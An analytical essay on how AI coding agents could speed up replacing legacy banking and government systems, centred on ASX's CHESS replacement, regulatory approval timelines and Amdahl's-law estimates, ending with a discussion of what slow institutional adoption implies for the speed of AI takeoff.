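Before the new system goes live, a senior official has to authorize it in writing and accept the remaining security risk. The official relies on a security plan, an independent assessment and a list of unresolved weaknesses. Agents can draft these documents, run the tests and fix many of the weaknesses. The law sets no minimum time for the review, so its length depends largely on how quickly people can check the evidence.

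| Rules | Evidence the institution produces | Fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience | Service maps, disruption limits, scenario tests | No general waiting period |
| UK senior managers | Records showing that the executive took reasonable steps | No general waiting period |
| EU DORA | Risk assessments, test results, change records, plans for leaving a supplier | At least 12 weeks for the active part of a simulated attack, which selected firms normally undergo every three years |
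| US bank examinations | Project plans, conversion results, checks on suppliers | Notice within 30 days after certain contracts begin |
| US federal security authorization | Security plan, assessment, list of weaknesses | None for the authorization itself; 30 days of public comment if the agency plans new ways of sharing personal records |
| US federal procurement | Requirements, evaluation of bids | Usually 15 days' notice and 30 days for bids; up to 100 days for a protest |

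### The first attempt to replace CHESS

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) has been trying to replace CHESS for about ten years. CHESS, the Clearing House Electronic Subregister System, records who owns shares in Australian companies and exchanges shares for money after each trade. Brokers, banks and share registries (which keep lists of shareholders for companies) connect their software to it. If ASX changes the messages that CHESS sends and receives, they all have to change their software too.

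ASX began the project in 2016–17 and planned to go live in April 2023, according to techpartner.news' *ASX hit with $20.5 million penalty*. The original design used a permissioned distributed ledger, which is similar to the blockchains behind cryptocurrencies but open only to approved members, according to iTnews' *ASX faces $20.5m penalty for failed blockchain-based system replacement*. On February 10, 2022, ASX told investors the project was "progressing well". About six weeks later, it announced a delay was very likely. A late software release had pushed back the accreditation of outside software companies from the end of April to July, according to FX News Group's *ASX advises of strong likelihood of delay to CHESS replacement go-live date*. That November, ASX paused the project and wrote off about A$250 million.

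At that point brokers and registries were waiting for ASX, so the failure shows how one late release can delay work at many other companies. It is poor evidence that outside parties hold projects back.

An outage followed an upgrade to ASX's trading platform in November 2020. A year later, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) added conditions to the licenses of ASX's clearing and settlement companies. One required an independent expert to assess how ASX checked the CHESS project. ASX appointed the accounting firm EY in December 2021, seven weeks before it told investors that the project was going well. The added oversight did not prevent that announcement or the write-off.

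In 2024, ASIC sued ASX over the announcement. ASX admitted in June 2026 that it had been misleading, according to ASIC's *ASX admits misleading conduct relating to CHESS replacement project* (2026). The following month, Markovic (2026) ordered ASX to pay a A$20.5 million penalty in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)*. ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026) warns companies about misleading reports on a project's progress, "including where the completion of that project involves third parties".

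### The part of CHESS that ASX has replaced

In November 2023 ASX chose a commercial product from Tata Consultancy Services and split the work into two releases. Release 1 covers clearing, which works out what each broker owes after a day's trading, and Release 2 covers settlement and the ownership records.

Release 1 of ASX's CHESS project went live on April 20, 2026. ASX had only a small group to coordinate, because the release mainly affected the few market operators that send trades to CHESS. EY's report for ASX (2026) describes two dress rehearsals and two rounds of parallel tests, the first of which processed more than 34 million trades. The new system handled over 3.5 million trades on its first day and ran without interruption for its first week. ASX expected the release to cost about A$125 million, according to FX News Group's *ASX confirms Release 1 of CHESS Project ready to provide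 clearing services*.

Between May 2024 and April 2026, auditors and other reviewers completed 38 reviews of Release 1, covering matters such as testing, security, data migration and the cutover plan. EY found that some reviews ran late because ASX had changed its milestones or finished its tests late. The late reviews did not affect the decision to go live. So the reviews often waited for the project, and faster testing would have let the reviewers start sooner. (EY carried out three of the 38 reviews and has an interest in showing that they worked well.)

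### Waiting for 24 software suppliers

Release 2 involves almost everyone else in the market. ASX estimates its cost at A$270–320 million, according to FX News Group's *ASX announces implementation plan for Release 2 of CHESS system*. ASX's *CHESS Public Roadmap Update* (2026) says ASX aims to finish most of its own programming by the end of 2027, but the system won't go live until 2029.

ASX settled on this timetable after brokers, registries and others sent 37 submissions on an earlier draft. In response, it changed when outside companies would start building and testing, adjusted the final rehearsals and added formal checks on whether the industry was keeping up. ASX's *CHESS replacement Consultation on the Scope and Implementation of Release 2* (2024) puts the launch between April and December 2029 and says ASX will try to give at least 12 months' notice of the date. The calendar for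 rule changes comes from ASX's *Implementation and Transition Working Group* (2026).

| When | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| From March 2026 | Software suppliers test new messages as ASX releases them in batches |
| Mid-2027 to late 2028 | ASX consults on its operating rules, responds and gives notice of the changes |
| September 2027 to January 2028 | Suppliers prove that their software works with the new system |
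| End of 2027 | ASX finishes its main build |
| From June 2028 | Brokers, registries and payment providers test their own systems and procedures |
| April to December 2029 | Release 2 goes live |

Suppliers of software for connecting to CHESS have been slow to start testing. ASX's *CHESS Project Implementation & Transition Working Group* (2026) reports that by August 18, more than four months after the first batch of messages became available, 15 of the 24 suppliers had begun testing everything in it. ASX's measures called for corrective action if a supplier had not done so by July 31. Only two had begun testing everything in the second batch, which was six weeks old. Some of the others planned to test later or ask for exemptions, so they weren't necessarily having difficulty.

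This work suits coding agents because ASX has documented the message formats and its test system accepts or rejects each message, so an agent can correct its code and try again. The suppliers' slow start may be due more to other priorities than to difficult programming. ASX also plans to pay up to A$70 million to support the industry's participation, under what Markets Media's *ASX announces plan for Release 2 of CHESS project* calls a partnership program.

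A launch date depends on every important supplier being ready. If each of the 24 has a 95% chance of being ready on a given date, and their delays are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.95^24, or about 29%. If agents raise each supplier's chance to 99%, the joint chance rises to about 79%. ASX therefore gains much more if agents spread through the whole industry than if only its own programmers use them.

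ASX itself started testing the second batch late because its staff were busy with Release 1. ASX's *CHESS Replacement Technical Committee Minutes* (2026), from its July meeting with the industry, list three new risks: complicated features in the fifth batch, company acquisitions in the industry, and firms not being ready for functions that ASX plans to make mandatory. Agents could help with the complicated features and with getting firms ready, but they can't do much when a broker's new owner wants it to use different software.

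Even if ASX finished building Release 2 tomorrow, it would probably not go live for well over a year, because the rule changes, accreditation and rehearsals would still remain. But few of these periods are fixed by law. ASX itself promised the 12 months' notice, and the industry helped set the timetable in 2024, when coding agents were much weaker. ASX planned to review the timetable again in the last quarter of 2026. Firms that now write code faster could use such reviews to ask for an earlier date, although in July the question was whether the current date was still realistic.

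Some approvals depend on the law. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2025) says ASX's settlement company should apply for approvals under payments law, or in one case show that an existing approval will remain valid. These approvals protect payments and share transfers from being undone if a participant becomes insolvent. An agent can draft the legal analysis, but the Reserve Bank must be satisfied with it.

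### Who pays for a failure

Managers have good personal reasons to leave an old system alone. If a new system fails in its first week, everyone knows who approved it. If it works, customers notice nothing, and most of the savings arrive years later, perhaps under a different manager. The risk of keeping the old system grows slowly and falls on whoever is in charge when it breaks.

Leaving an old system alone isn't safe either. The old CHESS system had a settlement failure in December 2024. ASX then strengthened its staffing and emergency arrangements, and in September 2026 the Reserve Bank of Australia raised ASX's operational risk rating from "not observed" to "partly observed". The bank's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2026) attributes the better rating to specific work on CHESS, not to a broader improvement at ASX.

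In December 2025, ASIC ordered ASX to hold an extra A$150 million in capital, and ASX cut the dividend it pays shareholders from 85% to 75% of underlying profit to help raise it, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's ASX says 'turning point' reached after trading outages* (2026). ASX also expects operating expenses to rise by 18–21% this financial year. Regulators can therefore make it expensive to neglect old systems, which partly offsets managers' reasons to delay replacing them.

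The same pressure can slow a replacement by taking people away from it. Since 2023, ASX has listed 55 pieces of work to keep the old CHESS reliable, and it had finished 42 by April 2026. It plans to continue such work until 2032 if necessary. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted in 2025 that the same key staff were supporting the replacement, the legacy systems and other programs. Agents could take over some of the maintenance and free these people for decisions that only they can make.

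Cheaper code could also make it easier to admit that a project is failing. Executives may find it painful to abandon A$250 million of work and keep hoping that the next release will save it. Krieger threw away two complete ports before keeping the third. An institution that can afford to discard its code has less reason to defend a bad design, at least until it has persuaded dozens of other companies to build software for that design.

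### Budgets and contracts

US federal agencies start preparing budget requests about a year and a half before the money becomes available. If Congress hasn't agreed on a budget by then, it usually passes temporary funding, under which agencies generally can't start new projects, so an agency could miss its chance to begin a port that would take AI agents two months. AI agents help most when they make the work cheap enough to fit into an existing maintenance budget.

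A shorter project also needs approval in fewer budget rounds, which may be one of the largest indirect benefits of faster coding for governments.

A bank that runs a vendor's package often has no contractual right to the source code, and its license may forbid copying the product's design or disassembling the program. An agent might be able to rebuild such a program by observing how it behaves, as in the gotree test, but the bank would need its lawyers' approval first. The bank may also have to pay for the old product until the contract ends, so a rewrite finished three years early would save little money before then.

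Agents do weaken suppliers' bargaining power in one respect. Suppliers can charge a lot for changes partly because few other people understand their code, but a bank that owns its code can now ask an agent to explain it and make the change. DORA also requires banks to have plans for leaving suppliers that support critical functions. Such a plan is much more credible if the bank has tested a replacement, and agents make replacements cheaper to build.

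### Needless delay or necessary protection

Critics of the regulators can point to real drawbacks. Australia can't shorten the time between a share trade and its settlement from two business days to one until at least a year after Release 2, or April 2030 at the earliest. American markets made that change in 2024. Until then, Australian brokers must tie up money for the extra day, and each month of delay keeps ASX dependent on an old system. Reviews also take time from the experts who have to finish the work, and dozens of them is a lot for a system that worked on its first day.

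The other view is that the system worked on its first day because people had checked it so thoroughly. TSB had much weaker evidence that its new system would work when it switched, and two regulators later fined the bank. A failed settlement system could stop brokers across Australia from delivering shares or paying for them. The companies that run critical systems suffer only part of such harm, so they have too little reason to be careful unless someone makes them.

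The past cases support strong requirements for evidence more than long waits. TSB needed a few more hours of testing on both data centers, and ASX's first project needed honest progress reports, but neither needed an extra year for its own sake. Regulators could therefore accept test results as institutions produce them and review each part of a system as it becomes ready, which would speed up good replacements without lowering standards. ASX's reviewers already did some of this by examining Release 1 in stages.

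If agents let twenty banks prepare replacement systems in the same year, regulators used to reviewing two or three a year could become the bottleneck. They could use AI to check test records and look for gaps, but they would need enough technical staff to judge the results.

### Rules for AI-written code

Financial regulators' rules on AI mostly cover models that make decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. A ledger that an agent has rewritten in Java is ordinary software once it is running, so the rules on testing, security and changes apply as they would if people had written it.

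In October 2024, the German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, issued joint guidance on AI coding assistants. They warned that the tools do not replace experienced developers, and advised companies to expand their quality checks to keep pace with the extra code. They also wanted developers to check and understand what the tools produce. That was sensible when assistants suggested a few lines at a time, but nobody can do it literally for a port of a million lines.

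DORA's approach suits large ports better because it requires tests and independent approval but doesn't require a person to read every line. A bank could have people approve the translation rules and test results instead. It is less clear whether one AI model's review of another's code counts as independent, especially if both models come from the same company and tend to miss the same mistakes. Until regulators settle this, a cautious bank should treat the AI review as evidence and have someone outside the project decide whether to approve the code. A merge approved only by bots, like Bun's, would be hard to defend to a bank examiner.

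## How long a whole replacement takes when agents write the code

Even if agents could write all the code for a new ledger overnight, the bank would still have to study the old ledger, test the new one, move the accounts and get approval. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, described a similar limit in 1967, when engineers hoped to make computers faster by adding processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest takes as long as before, which limits the total gain. This principle, now called Amdahl's law, applies equally well to projects.

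Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes to the work agents speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster they make it. The whole project then becomes this many times as fast:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose coding takes a quarter of a project, so *p* is 0.25. If agents write the code 20 times as fast, the whole project goes 1.31 times as fast. If they write it instantly, the figure rises only to 1.33.

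### An illustrative timetable

This table assumes a project that would take 60 months without agents, a little less than the six years that Commonwealth Bank and Bendigo Bank needed. The split between steps is invented because good breakdowns are scarce.

| Step | Months without agents | Assumed speed-up | Months with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 12 | 3.3 times | 3.6 |
| Coding | 15 | 20 times | 0.8 |
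| Testing | 15 | 3 times | 5.0 |
| Data and cutover | 10 | 1.25 times | 8.0 |
| Approval | 8 | None | 8.0 |
| Total | 60 | 2.4 times | 25.4 |

The speed-up for analysis is what Kalohia reported for a tool that extracts business rules. It measures hours of work, so calendar time may fall less if analysts spend weeks waiting for experts to answer questions. The speed-up for coding is lower than the roughly thirtyfold Sumner estimated for Bun. The figures for testing and cutover are guesses. Approval stays at eight months, although few of the waiting periods are fixed by law and agents could prepare much of the evidence sooner.

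With agents, coding falls from 25% of the schedule to 3%, while cutover and approval grow from 30% to 63%. Raising the coding speedup from 20 times to 100 times would save only another 18 days, whereas doubling the speed of testing again would save two and a half months. Raising the speedup for data work and cutover from 1.25 times to 2 times would save three months. Even if analysis, coding and testing took no time, the project would still take 16 months, which is 3.75 times as fast as without agents.

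### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one thing at a time and keeps the other speed-ups. It gives durations with and without agents because some of the changes would affect both kinds of project.

| Change to the example | Months without agents | Months with agents | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding takes half the original time, and the other steps shrink in proportion | 60 | 17.9 | 3.3 times |
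| The bank spends 15 months on data and cutover to move customers more gradually | 60 | 32.4 | 1.9 times |
| Reviewers do all their work during testing and cutover | 52 | 17.4 | 3.0 times |
| The institution can switch only in January, and starts in January | 60 | 36 | 1.7 times |
| The first design fails when testing begins, and the team starts again | 87 | 29.8 | 2.9 times |

Coding might take half the time at an institution that writes its own software instead of installing a package.

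Running steps at the same time shortens a replacement with or without agents, but it can also cancel the time agents save. Suppose a bank's staff clean up customer records during the 15 months when programmers are writing code. If the cleaning still takes 15 months, the project won't finish any sooner, even if agents write the code instantly.

If an institution can switch systems only on fixed dates, a small delay can postpone the switch by much longer. On the assumptions above, a tax agency that starts in January 2027 would be ready in February 2029. If it can switch only in January, it has to wait until January 2030. Saving another six weeks, for example by testing 4.2 times as fast instead of three times, would let it switch a year earlier.

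Agents also reduce the time lost to a bad start. With agents, the team in the example begins testing and finds that the design is wrong after less than five months, instead of 27. This could matter a lot to an agency like Veterans Affairs, which has had to start again three times.

The gain could be much larger for an institution with many old systems. Suppose a government has ten systems like the one in the example and enough programmers to replace two at a time. The whole job takes 25 years. If agents let it work on all ten at once, and reviewers can keep up, it finishes in about 25 months, or 12 times as fast. But if the reviewers can approve only one system at a time, the last approval comes after 97 months, and the job is only three times as fast. With enough reviewers to approve three at a time, it takes about four years. In that situation, hiring reviewers would save far more time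 than buying better coding agents. (All of this assumes that each old system has its own experts, which was not the case at ASX.)

### Code written and software released

If finishing software takes much more than coding, AI should increase the code people write more than the software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

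Amdahl's formula implies that if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as fast, coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release, which is not far from the 25% in the example. This is a loose estimate, because 180% is the top of a range and a count of releases ignores how much each one contains.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is encouraging at least about mistakes that people notice quickly. But developers under orders to double their output can also raise this count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the count doesn't show when customers will get a finished product.

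Releases are the better measure for a legacy system. A bank can't use a new ledger that is 95% written.

### Social Security's 60 million lines

The most ambitious timetable was set before agents were good enough to make it plausible. In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, planned to move the Social Security Administration's software out of COBOL within months, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration’s software* (2025), citing *Wired*. The agency has more than 60 million lines of COBOL, including code that issues Social Security numbers and manages payments.

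A former senior technologist at the agency told *Wired* that testing alone would take several years and that a hurried rewrite could miscalculate payments or fail to send them. An internal document on the agency's priorities for that May did not mention the plan.

Eleven months later, the agency was working to a much slower timetable. The Social Security Administration's *Status of Open Government Accountability Office and Office of the Inspector General Recommendations*, current to February 25, 2026, describes the agency as modernizing its systems "over several years". The agency is putting off many fixes that auditors asked for so that it can build them into the new systems.

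According to the same document, 14 field offices were piloting new software for one kind of retirement claim by December 2024, and the agency released it nationally in September 2025. Staff still had to enter other benefit applications in the older program, the Modernized Claims System, and the agency was still adding features to that program in August 2025. The agency expected to finish the rollout and retire the old program by the end of September 2026.

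The agency has improved its service in other ways. Its online portal used to be down 29 hours a week for scheduled maintenance and is now available around the clock, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside SSA's Digital First Strategy to Modernize Services*. The average wait on its main phone line fell from 26 minutes to 8 in a year. The article describes the agency's modernization program but doesn't mention a COBOL rewrite. It is unclear whether the agency dropped the DOGE plan, postponed it or folded it into the slower program.

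This missed timetable is little guide to what agents could do now, because the models of March 2025 were far weaker. At Bun's cost per line, porting 60 million lines would cost about $18 million in model use, and agents working on many parts at once could plausibly write the code in months. But at Bun's rate, the port would still have nearly 1,600 regressions after passing its tests, and some would change what people receive. The former official's estimate for testing is probably too long if agents write the tests and explain the differences. If "several years" meant three, the threefold speed-up in the example would cut testing to one year, which is still longer than DOGE allowed for the whole project.

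### Itaú's batch jobs

Itaú Unibanco, one of the largest banks in Latin America, has a stronger claim because it is already moving software off its mainframe. In October 2026 the bank and GFT, a German IT services company, announced that AI agents had cut the time to migrate batch systems by up to 70% in a first phase. These systems handle daily closings, payments and reconciliation. According to GFT's press release, carried by BÖRSE ONLINE, the agents analyze the old code and help write and check the new code, while experts from both companies decide on the design.

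GFT also says that projects went up to 3.3 times as fast. IT Finanzmagazin's *GFT und Itaú Unibanco* (2026) points out that this is the same result in another form, since a job that takes 30% of the time goes 1/0.3, or 3.3, times as fast. The magazine also complains that neither company disclosed how long migrations took before or how many jobs they have moved. Without those figures, "up to 70%" could describe a typical job or the best of a handful. (The match with Kalohia's 3.3 for analysis is presumably a coincidence.)

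The result is at least believable, because batch work suits agents well. PYMNTS reports that the bank ran every rule the AI extracted through a validation framework, so the 70% saving does not seem to come from skipping checks. Amazon's Kalavade had earlier said the bank cut discovery and testing by more than 90%. If the two claims describe similar work, the smaller saving on the whole migration is what Amdahl's law would predict.

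The bank's full program has taken much longer. Itaú decided in 2018 to speed up its modernization and has been redesigning its checking-account platform since 2019, according to a staff talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The old platform had been running on the mainframe for more than 50 years. The bank has promised to have all its platforms in the cloud by 2028, and Datadog, one of its software suppliers, gives the same date.

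In June 2024 or earlier, when Itaú had modernized 70% of its workloads, its chief executive expected to complete the project in about two years and then start retiring the mainframe, according to BNamericas' *Brazil's Itaú to decommission legacy workloads following cloud move*. This target and the later one may not cover exactly the same work, but the completion date seems to have slipped by about two years.

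The talk helps explain where some of the time goes. The account platform has to approve or reject a payment in under a tenth of a second, handle 6,000 payments a second at peak, and be down for less than five minutes a month. Engineers tested four databases before choosing one. They also divided the new platform into cells, each with its own software and its own group of customers, so that a failure in one cell leaves the others running. Agents can build and test such designs much faster than people can, but the bank still has to meet the requirement its staff called non-negotiable, which is to move real balances to the new platform without a mistake.

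Suppose the batch jobs would have taken two years of a ten-year program, with no other work going on during that time. Cutting that time by 70% saves 1.4 years, which makes the whole program 1.16 times as fast. For a bank that starts today, agents could also help with the other eight years of work.

### Cisco's two engineers

In *Cisco chief found a 27-year-old ex-founder ‘buried away in the organization’* (Royle, 2026), Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, describes a plan to rewrite the company's legacy code with AI. Padmanabhan Krishnamurthy, a Cisco engineer, thought a two-person team could do it, and Patel gave him an unlimited budget for AI models. Krishnamurthy set himself four weeks to prove the idea, with a final goal of rewriting 98% of the code in 24 months.

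This is still only a target. Suppose Cisco has 50 million lines of legacy code, a made-up but reasonable figure for a large technology company. Each of the two engineers would have to get through about 49,000 lines every working day for two years. Sumner's agents ported Bun at roughly that pace for 11 days. Keeping it up for two years would require other people or agents to settle most of the questions that Sumner handled himself.

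Patel also spoke of refactoring, which usually means reorganizing code without changing what it does. If much of the code stays in its original language, the job will be easier than moving a COBOL ledger to Java. Cisco owns its code and can set its own priorities, so it avoids many of the approvals a bank needs. But customers run Cisco's software in their own networks, and many will want to test a rewritten version before installing it. In two years, the share of customers running the new code will be more informative than the share of lines rewritten. The remaining 2% could be the hardest part, and Cisco would have to keep the skills and tools to maintain it.

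Small teams can already replace some business systems quickly. *Production > Prototype* (Warner, 2026) describes how two engineers at NRC Health, a healthcare survey company, replaced an 18-year-old survey platform in 90 days. The platform supported 30–40% of the company's revenue and relied on Excel files and 10,000-line data scripts. Warner presented the case at an AI conference, but it is unclear how much of the speed came from AI. Some of it came from starting work at once instead of spending months on planning and hiring. Amdahl's law also supports starting at once where a company can accept the risk, because faster coding makes planning and hiring a larger share of the total time.

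### Gartner's forecast

In June, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted that more than 70% of mainframe exit projects begun in 2026 would fail to deliver the intended benefits, because organizations had overestimated what generative AI tools could do.

Gartner's analyst Alessandro Galimberti gives several reasons. Investors are pressing vendors to put AI into their products whether or not it improves them, so the vendors' marketing overstates what the tools can do with complex old code. Mainframe programs are often too important to be allowed to fail, and experienced staff are leaving. Gartner therefore recommends that many customers use AI to improve their programs on the mainframe. It advises medium-sized users to move only selected programs off it, and small ones to consider renting mainframe capacity from a provider. It predicts that by 2030, 75% of the vendors that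 help customers leave the mainframe will change their business models or close.

The warning about overconfidence is sensible, and buyers have good reason to distrust promises of a quick move off the mainframe, because the move involves work beyond coding. The loss of experienced staff is a weaker argument for staying, since a bank that keeps its mainframe also needs people who understand it.

Gartner's forecast is hard to interpret because the announcement contains no data or method and does not define "intended benefits". A bank could move all its programs, save half as much money as it had planned, and still count as a failure. The forecast is also close to what one might have predicted without AI, since McKinsey's estimate implies that about 70% of core banking transformations did not complete a full migration. If 70% of the 2026 projects disappoint, AI might have made no difference,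 or it might have helped while customers set more ambitious goals.

A fair test would start with a list of projects begun in 2026, including unannounced ones. At the start, each institution would record its budget, its deadline and the programs it planned to move. Researchers would then check, perhaps in 2031, which projects had met those goals and whether the mainframe had been shut down. They would also need similar projects from before 2025 for comparison, and a way to tell failures caused by the AI tools from those caused by funding, data or management. Fifty projects would be enough to distinguish a 70% failure rate from a 40% rate, but not from a 60% rate.

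Even a careful test would have trouble assessing the cause Gartner names, because the tools improve so quickly. OpenAI's scores on Vals AI's command-line programs, for example, nearly tripled. A bank that began its exit in early 2026 can discard its first translation and have a newer model write another, so the tools it started with may have little effect on the outcome.

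## What this implies for the speed of AI takeoff

Replacing a bank's ledger in 25 months instead of 60 would be fast by past standards, but slow if AI passes human experts in most fields within a few years, as some AI researchers expect. Whether slow replacements would slow AI takeoff depends on which of at least three meanings of "takeoff" is used.

### Three kinds of takeoff

People most often use "takeoff" to mean growth in what AI systems can do. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the blogger Noah Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco centers on an intelligence explosion, in which smarter AI makes itself smarter still, though he doubts that this is the right discussion to have. This growth happens inside a few companies and depends on their researchers, chips, data and code. The code is recent, and the companies can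 change it without a bank examiner's approval. They need older institutions to finance data centers and supply electricity, but banks and utilities can do this with the software they already have.

Takeoff can also mean growth in economic output, and legacy software affects part of that growth. A bank can use AI to answer customers or assess loans without rewriting its ledger software. But if that software posts deposits overnight, a business run by AI agents may have to wait until morning to spend the money from a sale it closed at noon.

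The last meaning is change in how institutions work, such as which benefits a government pays and how fast it can alter them. Legacy software matters most for this kind of change. Suppose AI puts many people out of work within a year and a government decides to pay them a new benefit. The benefits agency has to build the rules into its old programs, and if that takes two years, the money arrives two years late. In this case, legacy software would make a fast takeoff more dangerous by slowing the government's response without slowing AI.

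### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. The slow part is diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across organizations.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divides the path from a new AI ability to its effect on society into four stages. Developers improve their models, companies build products on them, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last often requires many people to agree. One example is air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the drawbacks.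 That fits GAO's finding that most of the Federal Aviation Administration's systems are unsustainable or may become so.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict that AI will stop improving, and they write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. New benchmark scores are therefore a weak test of it. Replacements of legacy systems are a better test because they go through all four stages.

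*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2026) describes knowledge work as a sandwich in which people decide what to do, do it and deliver the result, and AI mostly shortens the middle layer. When a bank replaces its ledger, someone decides which odd rules to keep, agents write and test the code, and the bank then has to move its customers and satisfy its regulator. The history of large replacements fits this description well. But agents can also do some of the work in the outer layers. Checking that TSB's two data centers had the same settings was part of delivering its new system, and an agent could have done it.

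According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the original essay, the essay also argues that each advance in AI has to wait until the previous one is widely used. If so, banks that are slow to adopt AI could hold back its abilities as well as its economic effects. But *Lab vs. Life* mentions that an AI that becomes extremely good at coding may pick up general skills that let it advance in other areas without much feedback. AI companies also get plenty of feedback from their employees, who use new models long before any bank does. The argument that slow adoption limits AI's abilities is therefore much weaker than the argument that it limits AI's economic effects.

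Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if companies achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research to produce better AI. Narayanan repeated in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework is correct unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break with the past.

In November, they also treated slow diffusion as something that reform might change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research group to study such bottlenecks and how to reform them. They complain that people often point to clinical trials as the obstacle to AI-designed drugs without asking whether testing could be faster. Banks could ask the same about parallel runs. If the point of running both systems for a year is to cover one year-end,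 a regulator might accept twenty simulated year-ends and a shorter run.

### Weak links

Economists make a related argument with a formula. Suppose production requires several tasks, and *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are the amounts that get done. Output is

*Y* = (*s*₁*X*₁^ρ + *s*₂*X*₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

The weights *s* add up to 1. The number ρ (rho) is below 1 and describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains. As σ approaches zero, the tasks can no longer replace each other, and the scarcest one limits output. Economists call such tasks weak links.

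Suppose two tasks have equal weights and both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then speeds up the first task but not the second.

| ρ | σ | Output if AI does 10 times as much of the first task | Output if it does an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.1 | Unlimited |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −9 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

With ρ = −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. The economy then behaves like a ledger replacement in which coding takes no time and everything else takes as long as before. (People who used to do the first task could move to the second. If all of them did, the limit in the middle row would be 4 instead of 2.)

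If ρ stays at −1 and software makes up 2% of the economy, free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. If AI could do an unlimited amount of half of all tasks, output would double. At 90% of tasks it would rise tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

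The argument therefore depends heavily on how soon that happens. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They argue that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. In an early version of their paper, AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026).

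Jones also considers a faster case, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, because it assumes automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. The two forecasts differ more in their assumptions about AI's future abilities than in their economics.

The formula also treats ρ as a constant, which is doubtful over decades. *GATE* (2025) describes a growth model that uses a single fixed ρ for people and AI, but says the real relationship is likely to be much richer and to change over time. Its model also leaves out rules that could stop AI from doing certain jobs, which would slow growth further. However, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues built a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances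 fast enough.

A bank's ledger may not be a weak link in this sense. It already handles an enormous volume of transactions, and would keep doing so if the rest of the economy grew by 20%. It becomes a weak link when people want something it can't do. Australia, for example, can't shorten share settlement by a day until ASX has finished replacing CHESS. The slower settlement costs money, but only a small amount compared with the output of the firms whose shares are traded.

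### A software intelligence explosion

The argument for a fast takeoff has little to do with banks. In its usual form, AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and the better software lets the same chips do more research. Forethought, a research organization, calls the result a software intelligence explosion. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a similar process at a fictional company.

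Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before. Suppose AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips take 12 months to double the efficiency of their software. The same chips can then run twice as many of them. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling.

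The best evidence on the early part of this loop comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

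A doubling of speed does not by itself amount to an explosive takeoff. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Nobody has shown that the acceleration will compound.

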